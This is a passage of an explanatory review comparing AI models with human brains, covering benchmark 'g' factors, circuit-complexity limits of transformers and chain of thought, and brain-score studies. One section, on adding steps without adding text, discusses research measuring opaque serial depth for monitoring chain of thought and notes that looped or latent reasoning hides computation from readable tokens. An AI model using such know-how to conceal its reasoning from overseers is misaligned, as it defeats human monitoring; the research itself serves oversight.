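Chilson and Schwitzgebel would be wrong about the scale if a single number predicted how well any system, human or artificial, would do on any task. Among AI models, one number can capture most of the variation in test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. Across 19 models and five tests, it accounted for 90 percent, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical studies of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for a single factor across 156 models and ten tests.

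These results are weaker evidence than they look. In children, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models do better than older ones at almost everything, so their scores rise together whatever the cause. Krakauer points this out, and also found that the figure on a set of four tests fell from 92 percent to 64 percent after reasoning models arrived, although the 64 percent is based on only four models.

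*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes two possible explanations for the pattern. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything, or developers may be paying to improve many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual test that they couldn't have trained for and checking whether the scores follow the general trend. If they did, that would favour one deep ability and count against Chilson and Schwitzgebel. However, outsiders can't easily tell which tests would be unusual, because they don't know what the models saw in training.

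A scale that fits models may not fit people. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put both on the same scale. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI but score near chance on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single index can produce both rankings. The lab therefore estimated four skills for each model and for nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Using four skills predicted held-out scores much better than using one. Models were ahead of every group on scientific knowledge, which the lab attributes more to broad recall than to ability to do science. On abstract puzzles, the best models had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

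That is the uneven profile that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, though the data are limited. The lab had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test and test-taker, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. The lab also forecasts that models will catch up with experts on abstract puzzles in spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by mid-2028.

If models surpass every group of people on every skill, the prediction that people will keep some advantages will look doubtful, even if the models remain better at some skills than others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could still answer that people are better at some untested task. They could always give that answer because the number of possible tasks is unlimited, so a fair test requires them to name the tasks in advance.

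## What transformers and recurrent networks can compute

The strongest claim in the debate is that transformers and brains compute different functions, and it is the only one that mathematicians can address with theorems. They have shown that a transformer almost certainly cannot solve, in one forward pass, some problems that are easy to work out step by step, and that chain of thought removes this limit.

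### Circuits of fixed depth

The proofs compare a transformer with a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A threshold circuit also has majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. If all the gates can work in parallel, the depth determines how long the circuit takes.

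Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a separate circuit for every input length n. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems for which all these circuits can have the same depth while their size grows only polynomially, for example as n². P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially. P contains everything in TC0, because a computer can work through the gates one at a time. Most researchers believe that P contains much more, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved it.

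Circuits of fixed depth can count if they have majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. To test whether at least two of five inputs are 1, we feed all five into a majority gate along with two extra inputs that are always 1. The gate outputs 1 only if at least four of the seven are 1, so at least two of the original five must be. A row of such gates, one for each possible total, counts any number of inputs at once. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can also multiply and divide numbers of any length.

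A forward pass stays within TC0 because each layer can be replaced by a threshold circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the number of positions, n. Attention takes a weighted average over all n positions, and threshold circuits can add n numbers at a fixed depth. The other operations in a layer work on one position at a time, so their depth doesn't depend on n either. Since the number of layers is fixed, the total depth is too.

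The result depends on how precisely the model stores its numbers. The usual proof assumes that, for an input of length n, the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, which is enough to write down a position in the input. If the number of bits never grows, a model cannot spread its attention evenly over a very long input, because 1/n eventually rounds to zero. The model can then compute only what circuits can compute without majority gates. Unlimited precision could let a model compute functions outside TC0, but no real chip has unlimited precision.

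### Five cups

Suppose someone puts five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and then swaps two of them at a time, n times. The input is the list of swaps, and the task is to find the final order of the cups. If the swaps are positions "1 and 3", "3 and 5" and "1 and 2", the row goes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then BCEDA. Anyone can solve this by writing down the new arrangement after each swap. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so each step is a lookup in a small table.

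A single forward pass has to produce the final arrangement without writing down the intermediate ones. In 1986 David Barrington showed that combining rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) explains that if a transformer of fixed depth could track the cups in one pass for every n, everything in NC1 would also be in TC0. Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely, though they have not ruled it out. A fixed-depth circuit can track four cups, because rearrangements of four items break down into a few stages of counting that it can handle.

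The same argument applies to tasks that look more like ordinary inference. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), the model is given the links of two separate chains of equal length and has to find the last item in the chain that contains a given item. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for every length without a chain of thought.

However, we can track the cups without going through the swaps one by one. We can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time. Each round halves the list, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 swaps to a single rearrangement. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses this kind of halving to build transformers that can track the state of any finite automaton, a machine with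 a fixed number of possible states. These transformers need no chain of thought, but their number of layers has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps. If each halving took two layers, a model with 60 layers could track about a billion swaps, far more than current models can take in. So the theorem about TC0 doesn't prevent a real model from tracking the cups through any list it could read. Training is a more likely obstacle, and Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train on tasks of this kind.

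### What recurrent networks gain and lose

A conventional recurrent network can track the cups easily. It reads one swap at a time and needs to store only the current arrangement, which takes seven bits. It performs one step per swap, so its serial depth grows with the length of the input.

Recurrent networks are limited by their memory. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a network with B bits of internal state can be in at most 2ᴮ states, so it is a finite automaton. Suppose the network has to check whether two strings of 1,000 bits are identical. If it reads them once, one after the other, it must remember the entire first string, which takes 1,000 bits. A transformer doesn't have this problem, because it can look back at both strings and compare all the positions at once. The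 paper also shows that a recurrent network that can read and write on an unlimited tape can do anything a Turing machine can.

The restriction that lets some newer recurrent networks train in parallel can also remove their advantage on the cups. Zubić and colleagues cite work that places several of these designs in TC0 along with transformers, although designs with richer updates can do more. So dividing networks into transformers and recurrent networks can be misleading, because what matters for the cups is whether a network has to finish each step before it can start the next.

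### What each extra token adds

With chain of thought, a transformer's steps run in sequence, because every token it writes becomes input to the next pass. To track the cups, the model writes the new arrangement after each swap. Each pass then only has to find the latest arrangement and the next swap, and *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* reports that one or two layers are enough for this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested the idea on four arithmetic problems. Transformers could solve the three serial ones only with chain of thought.

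How much computational power a model gains from chain of thought depends on how the chain's length grows with the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out most of this relationship in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing beyond TC0 |
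| Proportional to n | Anything a finite automaton can, including the cups, but nothing that takes a Turing machine much more than n² steps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

To prove that long chains are so powerful, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. Each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote on its tape, and whether it then moved left or right. The tape itself is not stored, so the transformer has to work out which symbol the machine is now reading. It adds up all the past moves to get the current position, then uses attention to find the last time the machine was there and what it wrote. For example, if the machine has moved right, right and left, it is back where it was at the second step, so the transformer looks up the symbol written at that step.

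A transformer can therefore simulate t steps of a Turing machine with about t tokens. A Turing machine needs about t² steps to simulate a chain of t tokens (if the chain is at least as long as the input), because each new token may depend on all the earlier ones. For example, if the input has length n, a chain of about n³ tokens can do whatever a Turing machine does in n³ steps, and a Turing machine can simulate that chain in about n⁶ steps. Both are polynomial in n, so chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P.

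Merrill and Sabharwal used a somewhat simplified transformer, in which attention puts all its weight on the best match or divides it equally between ties. They also slightly generalised the step that rescales vectors between layers. Brösamle and Eckstein proved a similar result for ordinary softmax attention with rounded numbers by letting the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the machine's running time. They calculate that 16-bit numbers are precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

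A transformer with no limit on its chain is universal in the sense Deutsch's argument requires. Real models have limited contexts, but they can summarise their work and continue from the summary alone. The context then only has to fit what the computation needs to store, however long it runs. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic search. Models that wrote summaries solved very hard puzzles reliably, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the text got too long. Making the models larger helped, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

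The theorems also show that no fixed budget of tokens is enough for every problem. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that slightly longer chains can always solve more problems, provided the chains are at least as long as the input. For example, a transformer can solve some problems with about n^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. They extended to transformers the classical theorem that computers can solve more problems with more time, using the imitations in both directions. Unlike the result about the cups, theirs doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture.

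A chain of polynomial length can still be impractically long. If the input has 10,000 tokens, a chain of n² tokens has 100 million, and a model writing 100 tokens a second would need more than 11 days to finish it.

### Adding steps without adding text

Engineers can also increase serial depth without making a model write more. A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. In other designs, the model feeds its final vector into the next pass instead of a chosen token, so it reasons in vectors that never become text.

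Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, showed that loops and tokens can be largely interchangeable. In their construction, a transformer that loops L times packs L steps of a chain of thought into each token, so eight loops would shorten a chain of 8,000 tokens to 1,000. The number of visible tokens is then a poor guide to how much serial computation the model has done. The construction is purely theoretical and assumes that the right information is already in the model's memory at the start. Zhou and Lu suspect that such a model could be hard to train, because text contains no examples of the steps it must do silently.

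Researchers who want to monitor AI have begun measuring how much a model can compute between one readable token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest sequence of elementary operations in which each depends on the one before. Adding 4,096 numbers counts as 12 operations, because many pairs can be added at the same time. For a forward pass through one of Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound ranges from 4,490 to 11,662 sequential operations, depending on the model's size. In a standard transformer, the figure depends mainly on the number of layers. If a model reasons in hidden states, the figure is multiplied by the number of hidden steps.

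So far, companies seem to have added serial steps mainly by having models write more. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure and found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. None of the open models that use chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. After outsiders raised concerns about the design of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

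The measured depth depends on what researchers treat as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and then revises them in several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model, assuming 48 rounds and unreadable drafts. If the drafts count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. Readability matters for monitoring but doesn't affect what the model can compute, because it runs the same serial steps either way.

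### Whether important problems are serial

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that serial steps will become a bottleneck for AI. They say many important problems in reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems require more serial computation, and that adding more parallel computation isn't enough. In their example, several people could fill in different squares of an easy Sudoku puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each square may depend on the one filled in before it.

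They call a problem inherently serial if threshold circuits of polynomial size can't solve it even when their depth can grow as a power of log n. The five-cups problem is parallel by this definition, because repeated halving solves it. A better example of a serial problem is predicting Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that all update together. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell after n updates is P-complete, meaning that a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. Colliding billiard balls are just as hard to predict in general, because someone could arrange them to act as a computer.

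Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes some problems in P have no fast parallel solution, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. They also note that it concerns the worst cases, so a parallel shortcut might work for most cases that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer might be good enough. For problems outside P, they add, the amount of computation matters more than whether it is serial.

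It is unclear how much these limits matter in practice, because nobody has shown that typical scientific problems resemble the contrived case of predicting billiard balls arranged to work as a computer. The hypothesis also doesn't favour brains over language models, because Liu and colleagues include chain of thought among the methods that can solve serial problems, along with recurrence and repeated layers. If they are right, developers should expect more from longer reasoning or loops than from wider networks.

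Repeating a computation doesn't always let a model solve harder problems. A diffusion model starts with noise and refines it over many rounds, but Liu and colleagues prove that if the network used in each round is in TC0, the whole process is too, even with infinitely many rounds. The number of serial steps is therefore only an upper limit on how much useful serial work a model does.

### An experiment on when chain of thought helps

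*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested whether ideas like these predict how real models behave. Three open models from 2024, with 7 to 32 billion weights, answered five sets of questions under two conditions. In one, they could write up to 2,048 tokens, and in the other they had to answer almost immediately, usually within 32 tokens.

Chain of thought raised scores on two sets of mathematics problems by 54 to 68 percentage points. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, which depend more on knowledge, it added 0 to 4.6 points. In programming, it raised the largest model's score by 23.2 points but lowered the smallest model's by 28.7.

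Chain of thought also helped more on problems with more steps. Without it, the largest model solved 45.5 percent of competition problems whose solutions had one equation, but only 15.4 percent of those with seven or more. With it, the model solved 88.3 percent of the one-equation problems and 82.7 percent of the longer ones. On the easier of the two mathematics sets, chain of thought still helped when the test used new names and numbers, so the models weren't just recalling answers.

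Kurtulush had also predicted that chain of thought would hurt performance on questions that need little serial computation, but scores on the multiple-choice questions stayed level or rose slightly.

The experiment is useful, but it doesn't confirm the theorems. Kurtulush's predictions came from a proof that transformers with a given number of layers fail at long chains of dependent steps. The paper acknowledges that, for these models, the proof applies only to prompts of more than about 10^(10^34) tokens. The paper also calls the mathematics problems P-complete, which is wrong if taken literally. The term applies to problems that can grow without limit, and problems in the easier set have only two to eight steps. Circuits of fixed depth can do arithmetic, so they can also do eight steps of it. By the formal definition, the arithmetic in these problems therefore belongs in TC0.

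Kurtulush describes the labels as rough guides, and another language model often disagreed with them when asked to classify the individual questions. Extra computation could also explain part of the result more simply, since a model that writes 500 tokens does more computation of every kind than one that writes ten. The experiment couldn't separate this effect from that of serial steps. The results still suggest that models of this size run out of serial steps, or fail to learn how to use them, long before they reach any proven limit.

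### The brain has loops but slow parts

The brain is recurrent, so its wiring doesn't fix how many steps it can spend on a problem, but each step is slow. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while people can recognise a face or understand a word in about half a second. The brain must therefore do such things in about 100 steps. *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, a later paper, treats this hundred-step rule as a major constraint on any theory of behaviour and reports that AI programs for the same tasks needed millions of steps. It adds that one neuron can send another only a few bits in the time those 100 steps take, so most of the knowledge has to be in the connections.

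The rule implies that the brain does an enormous amount in parallel, which makes it look more like a transformer than a conventional program. A hundred steps is also roughly the number of layers in a large language model. If a recurrent network runs for only 100 steps, engineers can turn each step into a separate layer and get a network that computes the same thing without loops. So for judgements made at a glance, a deep enough network could compute in one pass whatever the brain computes with loops.

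The number of steps is only approximate, because a neuron can start firing before others have finished. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) discuss evidence that a neuron can provide most of its information about a face within a few tens of milliseconds, but their analysis of a network with sideways connections suggests that this can still leave time for signals to go round a loop.

Over longer periods the loops matter more. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, an hour of thought allows at most 360,000 steps in series, and fewer if some steps don't depend on the last or the person's mind wanders. By comparison, if attention and the feed-forward network in each layer count as one step each, a model with 100 layers takes 200 steps per token, or 2 million for a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens.

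One step by a neuron may be worth several layers. The artificial network described earlier needed five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron. If we count each neural step as five to eight steps, the hour of thought comes to between 1.8 and 2.9 million steps. Given how rough these assumptions are, a 10,000-token chain and an hour of human thought seem to allow similar amounts of serial computation. But at 100 tokens a second, the model finishes in less than two minutes.

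The model's steps may be less useful, though. The result of one pass can reach the lowest layers of the next only through the token the model chose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token carries at most 17 bits. The model can also use work from earlier passes, but only at the layer where it did that work or higher. In the brain, the activity of billions of neurons carries over from one moment to the next. The model's limit on what carries over is one reason engineers are interested in models that reason in hidden states.

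### What the theorems imply about real systems

TC0 and P describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but every real model has a maximum input length. For any finite set of questions, some circuit of small fixed depth can answer them all correctly, even if only by storing a huge table of answers. So the fact that a forward pass lies in TC0 can't explain why a particular model failed a particular test. To explain the failure, we would have to show that the task needs more steps than the model has layers, or that training didn't find a solution that fits in the model. The theorems also don't limit what AI can do, because developers can add layers, loops or tokens.

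These results do support a real difference between one forward pass and a process that can continue for as long as the problem requires. Byrnes was right to suspect in 2020 that a model that answers immediately can search only as far as its layers allow. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the single pass and the longer process can compute different sets of functions, and that difference comes from the architecture.

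But the same difference exists between a person's first impression and what they can work out in an hour with a notebook. People and transformers don't differ in this way when both can take their time and write things down. If the brain is an ordinary computer in Aaronson's sense, a brain and a transformer can each simulate the other with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps, provided both have enough memory and the transformer has a long enough chain of thought.

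The theorems therefore count against the claim that transformers and brains differ in what they can ultimately compute. They don't show whether the two use different algorithms, or whether a model relies on the steps it writes down. The later section on circuits covers the second question.

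## Whether language models' internal activity matches brain activity

To find out whether transformers and brains use different algorithms, many researchers have compared the activity inside them. They record people's brain activity while they follow a story, run the same story through a language model, and check whether the model's internal activity predicts the recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent studies that compared models with brain scans, and 22 of them used this method.

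### From a story to a brain score

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes that each contain a great many neurons. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used recordings of nine people listening to stories from a radio show, with 3,737 brain images for fitting and 291 for testing.

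They then ran the transcripts through each model. For every word, they gave the model up to 20 words of preceding text and saved the vector that each layer produced. Blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, so they matched each brain image with the model's activity at four different delays.

The next step is to fit a linear map from the model to the brain. For a single voxel, the prediction is ŷ = Xw, where each row of X contains the model's numbers for one brain image and w is a list of weights to find. Ridge regression, the usual method, chooses the w that minimises

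‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the voxel's recorded activity. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty is necessary because a model with 4,096 numbers per word and four delays needs 16,384 weights for each voxel. With only 3,737 images to fit, a map with that many free weights could reproduce the recordings perfectly, noise included.

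Researchers therefore test the map on text they did not use to fit it. They calculate the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, and average it over voxels.

Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1 with a recording, because part of every recording is noise. If the part that the story causes has variance S and the noise has variance N, the highest possible correlation, called the noise ceiling, is √(S/(S + N)). When N is three times S, the ceiling is √(1/4), or 0.5. A model with a raw correlation of 0.4 then gets a brain score of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

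### What "close to 100 percent" meant

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best transformers predicted close to 100 percent of the explainable variance in people's brain responses to sentences. The next year Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published a study that used electrodes on the surface of people's brains to record activity as they listened to a podcast, and concluded that brains, like language models, continually predict the next word. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found that a transformer's middle layers predict brain activity best. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) counts this result among the field's founding work.

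"Close to 100 percent" refers only to the explainable part of the recordings, which was small. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used one of the same datasets and put its noise ceiling at a correlation of 0.32. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so a model that reached this ceiling would account for about 10 percent of the variation in the recordings, and the rest would count as noise.

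The ceiling may also be too low. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examines the common ways of estimating it, including the one that Schrimpf, a co-author, introduced with his team in 2021. Researchers can't record the signal without the noise, so they usually estimate the ceiling from how well other people's recordings predict one person's. Those other recordings are noisy too, which can lower the estimate. In the example with three times as much noise as signal, two people's recordings would have a correlation of only 0.25 even if the story caused exactly the same signal in both, while a perfect model would reach 0.5.

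Averaging over many people removes most of the noise but doesn't correct for differences in how their brains respond. Schrimpf's method accounts for these differences by fitting a map from the other brains to each person's brain, then extrapolating to an unlimited number of people. Maier and colleagues show that the extrapolation still tends to give too low a ceiling, which may explain why some models have scored above 100 percent.

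If the true ceiling for Parra's data were 0.5, a model with a raw correlation of 0.32 would have a brain score of 64 percent instead of 100 percent. This is only an illustration, because Maier and colleagues tested their analysis on simulations and on people looking at pictures or watching television, not on language data. They recommend reporting a range of scores when researchers know only the ceiling's minimum value.

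High scores also depend on how researchers choose the test text. If they pick sentences at random, some test sentences come from the same passages as the training sentences, so the map can score well from the topic alone. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) held out whole topics for testing instead, which halved the raw scores of trained models.

### More capable models don't match better

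AlKhamissi and colleagues also tracked how the match between models and the brain changed during training. They tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at 34 points each. They compared the models with the brain's language network, a set of mostly left-sided regions that respond strongly to sentences but not to tasks such as arithmetic.

For about the first 128 million tokens of training, the models matched the brain no better than they had before training. The match then rose sharply and levelled off after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens, although training went on to 300 billion. It followed the models' grasp of grammar more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving after the match had levelled off. So getting better at reasoning doesn't seem to make a model more like this part of the brain.

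Models that predicted the next word better also matched brain activity better, but only for about the first 2 billion tokens of training. Within a transformer, the last layers are best at predicting the next word, but the middle layers usually match brain activity best. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argue in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that this could count against the theory that the brain works by predicting words. They suggest instead that learning to predict text leads a model to discover generally useful features of language, and that the brain uses many of the same features for its own purposes.

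Studies disagree about whether larger models match brain activity better. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, three groups found that they do, and one of these found that brain scores grow with the logarithm of model size. But a fourth group compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions and found that the benefit of size shrank or even reversed. Larger models produce longer vectors, which give the linear map more features to fit brain activity with, whether or not the model has learned anything brain-like. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used 128 units from every model, size no longer reliably predicted the match.

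Oota and colleagues found that models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, also found no consistent gain between about 7 and 14 billion. Earlier reports that larger models predict brain activity better may therefore reflect both a real improvement among small models and the advantage that longer vectors give the map.

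Vision models may behave differently. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), by researchers at Meta and the École Normale Supérieure, varied the size, training and data of a family of vision transformers. The largest models, trained on the most images of the kind people see, matched the brain best. They matched the early sensory areas first and needed much more training to match the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. But every model was a transformer, so the experiment can't show whether attention contributed to the match.

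### Untrained networks and simple cues

To find out what the architecture contributes, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared several kinds of network before training, with random weights. An untrained language model reached about half the brain score of a trained one. Transformers, two kinds of recurrent network, and an average of all the words' vectors each scored higher than networks that used only the last word. The improvement came from combining information from several words, and attention is only one way to do that.

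In an untrained transformer, the best match to brain activity came from attention combined with the signals that mark each word's position. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that these signals help the network follow how a sentence unfolds. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* offers a simpler explanation. Brain activity varies with a word's position in a passage and with word rate, the number of words a person hears in a given time, and a model's vectors contain information about both. In three datasets, word position and word rate accounted for more than 98 percent of what an untrained GPT-2 could predict. Untrained networks therefore provide little evidence that the transformer's design is naturally brain-like. The same two cues accounted for most, but not all, of what trained models predicted.

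Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, went further and required a match to pass four tests. A model's activity had to predict new recordings better than both simple cues and scrambled versions of the same activity, such as one shifted in time. It had to reproduce how different parts of the brain relate to each other. Removing one kind of information, such as how surprising each word was, had to worsen predictions of the matching brain responses more than predictions of other responses. Finally, the model had to come close enough to how well brain recordings agree with each other. Jia made 146 overall comparisons, and none passed any of the four tests. In every comparison, a control did at least as well as the real model.

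A method this strict might reject everything, so Jia checked that it could detect real patterns. It found an artificial signal planted in simulated data. It also detected brain responses to the timing of words and usually, where sound recordings were available, to changes in loudness. In the most demanding check, Jia replaced the language model with one brain recording session and tested it against another. In the Brain Treebank dataset, 744 of 864 comparisons passed the test of relations between brain areas. In a second dataset, where the comparisons were between different people, they did not pass overall.

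Even so, the reanalysis covers too little to overturn the earlier findings. Its six models have at most 1.7 billion weights, below the size at which Oota and colleagues found the match levelling off. Of the 146 comparisons, 134 came from a single dataset of magnetic recordings made outside the head, on which Jia couldn't run the most demanding check. Brain Treebank, which passed that check, supplied only six. Jia also counted 35 positive raw correlations in 414 prediction tests, so the analysis seems to have rarely reproduced the effect that earlier studies reported, much less accounted for it. Jia doesn't conclude that models and brains are unrelated, and accepts that such strict controls can remove some genuine signal. Still, a positive brain score means little until researchers have compared it with the scores of scrambled versions of the same model.

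### Changing the model to see what happens

Correlations can't show whether matching brain activity matters to a model's abilities. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* by training small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to match brain activity less. They used brain recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or a set of radio stories.

They gave each model a second output that learned to predict the brain recordings. But they reversed the signal that backpropagation passes from this output into the rest of the model, so the model changed in ways that made the recordings harder to predict. They also kept training it to predict words so that it wouldn't lose that ability. A control model had the same training but with the brain images in shuffled order, so there was no real relationship between the text and the images for it to unlearn.

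The two kinds of model remained about equally good at predicting words, but on more than 200 tests of language, the models trained away from the brain did worse than the controls significantly more often than they did better. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance on one set of recordings and was inconsistent on the other, where the training had reduced the match with brain activity less. Models trained towards the brain did better than the controls in every setting, although in some, the original model with no extra training did better still.

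This is good evidence that the match involves information that models use, but it doesn't show that they use it the way a brain does. Anything in a model that helps predict a person's response to a story is probably information about the story, such as who did what to whom. A model that loses this information should do worse on language tests, however brains process it. The control doesn't rule this out, because a model can unlearn shuffled images without losing any information about the text. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of information about language that doesn't help predict brain activity.

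Damage to a model's language abilities doesn't always reduce its match with brain activity. Oota and colleagues compressed models by storing their weights less precisely or deleting up to a quarter of them. This harmed the models' handling of grammar, word forms and connected text, but most compression methods barely changed how well the models predicted brain activity. So the brain recordings seem to reflect only some of the information about language that a model contains.

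Cui and colleagues damaged models more drastically. They used brain recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. In six multilingual models, they set to zero the 1 percent of weights that mattered most across all three languages. The correlation with brain activity fell by 60 percent on average, but the change also wrecked the models' ability to predict text. One model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Its vocabulary has only about 150,000 tokens, so it was doing much worse than random guessing. A model in that state would be expected to predict brain activity poorly.

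Their milder experiment is more informative. When they removed the weights most important to one language, the models mostly kept working but became worse at predicting the brain activity of people listening to that language. So something the models had learned about French, for example, helped predict brain activity in people listening to French.

### Why prediction can't identify an algorithm

A brain score measures whether a model contains the information that drives the brain's responses, in a form that a linear map can extract. It provides little evidence of how either system obtained that information. For example, to predict "are" rather than "is" in "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", a system must register that the subject is plural. A transformer can use attention to retrieve this information directly from "keys", while a recurrent network can carry it forward from word to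 word. These are different algorithms, but both networks end up representing a plural subject, so both will predict the activity of a voxel that responds to plural subjects.

A short piece of algebra makes the problem clearer. Suppose the activity of one network is X and the activity of another is XA, where A is any matrix that can be reversed. Every unit in the second network is then a mixture of units in the first. If weights w predict the brain from the first network, weights A⁻¹w do so from the second, because

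(XA)(A⁻¹w) = Xw

Ordinary regression gives the two networks identical scores, even though their units may do entirely different things. Ridge regression can give them slightly different scores, but only because its penalty favours some arrangements of the numbers over others.

The map also runs only from the model to the brain, so it can ignore any part of the model that has no counterpart in the brain. Vision models have this problem too. York University's *Rethinking brain like artificial intelligence a new study reveals hidden mismatches* (2026) describes a method for finding out which parts of a vision network match brain activity. Kohitij Kar, one of the researchers, wants more reliable models partly because his autism research uses them as a baseline for the typical brain.

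Brain scans are also too slow to show the individual steps of an algorithm. In the *Harry Potter* recordings, people read four words in the two seconds between brain images, and at about 10 milliseconds per step, their neurons could have taken 200 steps in a row. Electrodes and magnetic recordings are much faster, but even a perfect record of when each piece of information appears might fit several algorithms.

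Some evidence for the comparison goes beyond overall scores. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* examines what individual attention heads add to each word, rather than the finished vectors. Different heads predicted activity in different regions of the cortex, and these differences varied systematically with the heads' layer and how far back in the text they drew information from. This is closer to a comparison of algorithms, because it examines the steps by which the model combines words. But a head's output is still a set of features, and a brain could compute similar ones without attention. Parra found that the attention weights, which record how much each head draws on each word, were only marginally relevant to predicting brain activity. If the brain used the same kind of matching as attention, the weights might be expected to matter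 more.

In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to find sentences that would strongly activate people's language networks and others that would suppress them, and both kinds had the intended effect. A chance correlation between the model and brain activity would not have made this possible. But a model can predict brain activity well enough to influence it without processing language the way the brain does.

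Parra compared 19 language models with three transformers trained on proteins instead of text. The match with brain activity vanished in the protein models, so it can't come from the transformer's design alone. This supports the view that models and brains share something specific to language, but it also suggests that what they share comes from the training data. The match survived when Parra reduced the brain data to 50 dimensions. That doesn't remove the advantage models get from longer vectors, because only the brain data was reduced.

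The evidence makes it likely that language models and brains represent some of the same features of words and sentences. This counts against the idea that models process language completely differently from people, and somewhat supports Hinton's belief that they understand it much as people do. It isn't evidence that the brain uses attention, because recurrent networks can represent the same features without it.

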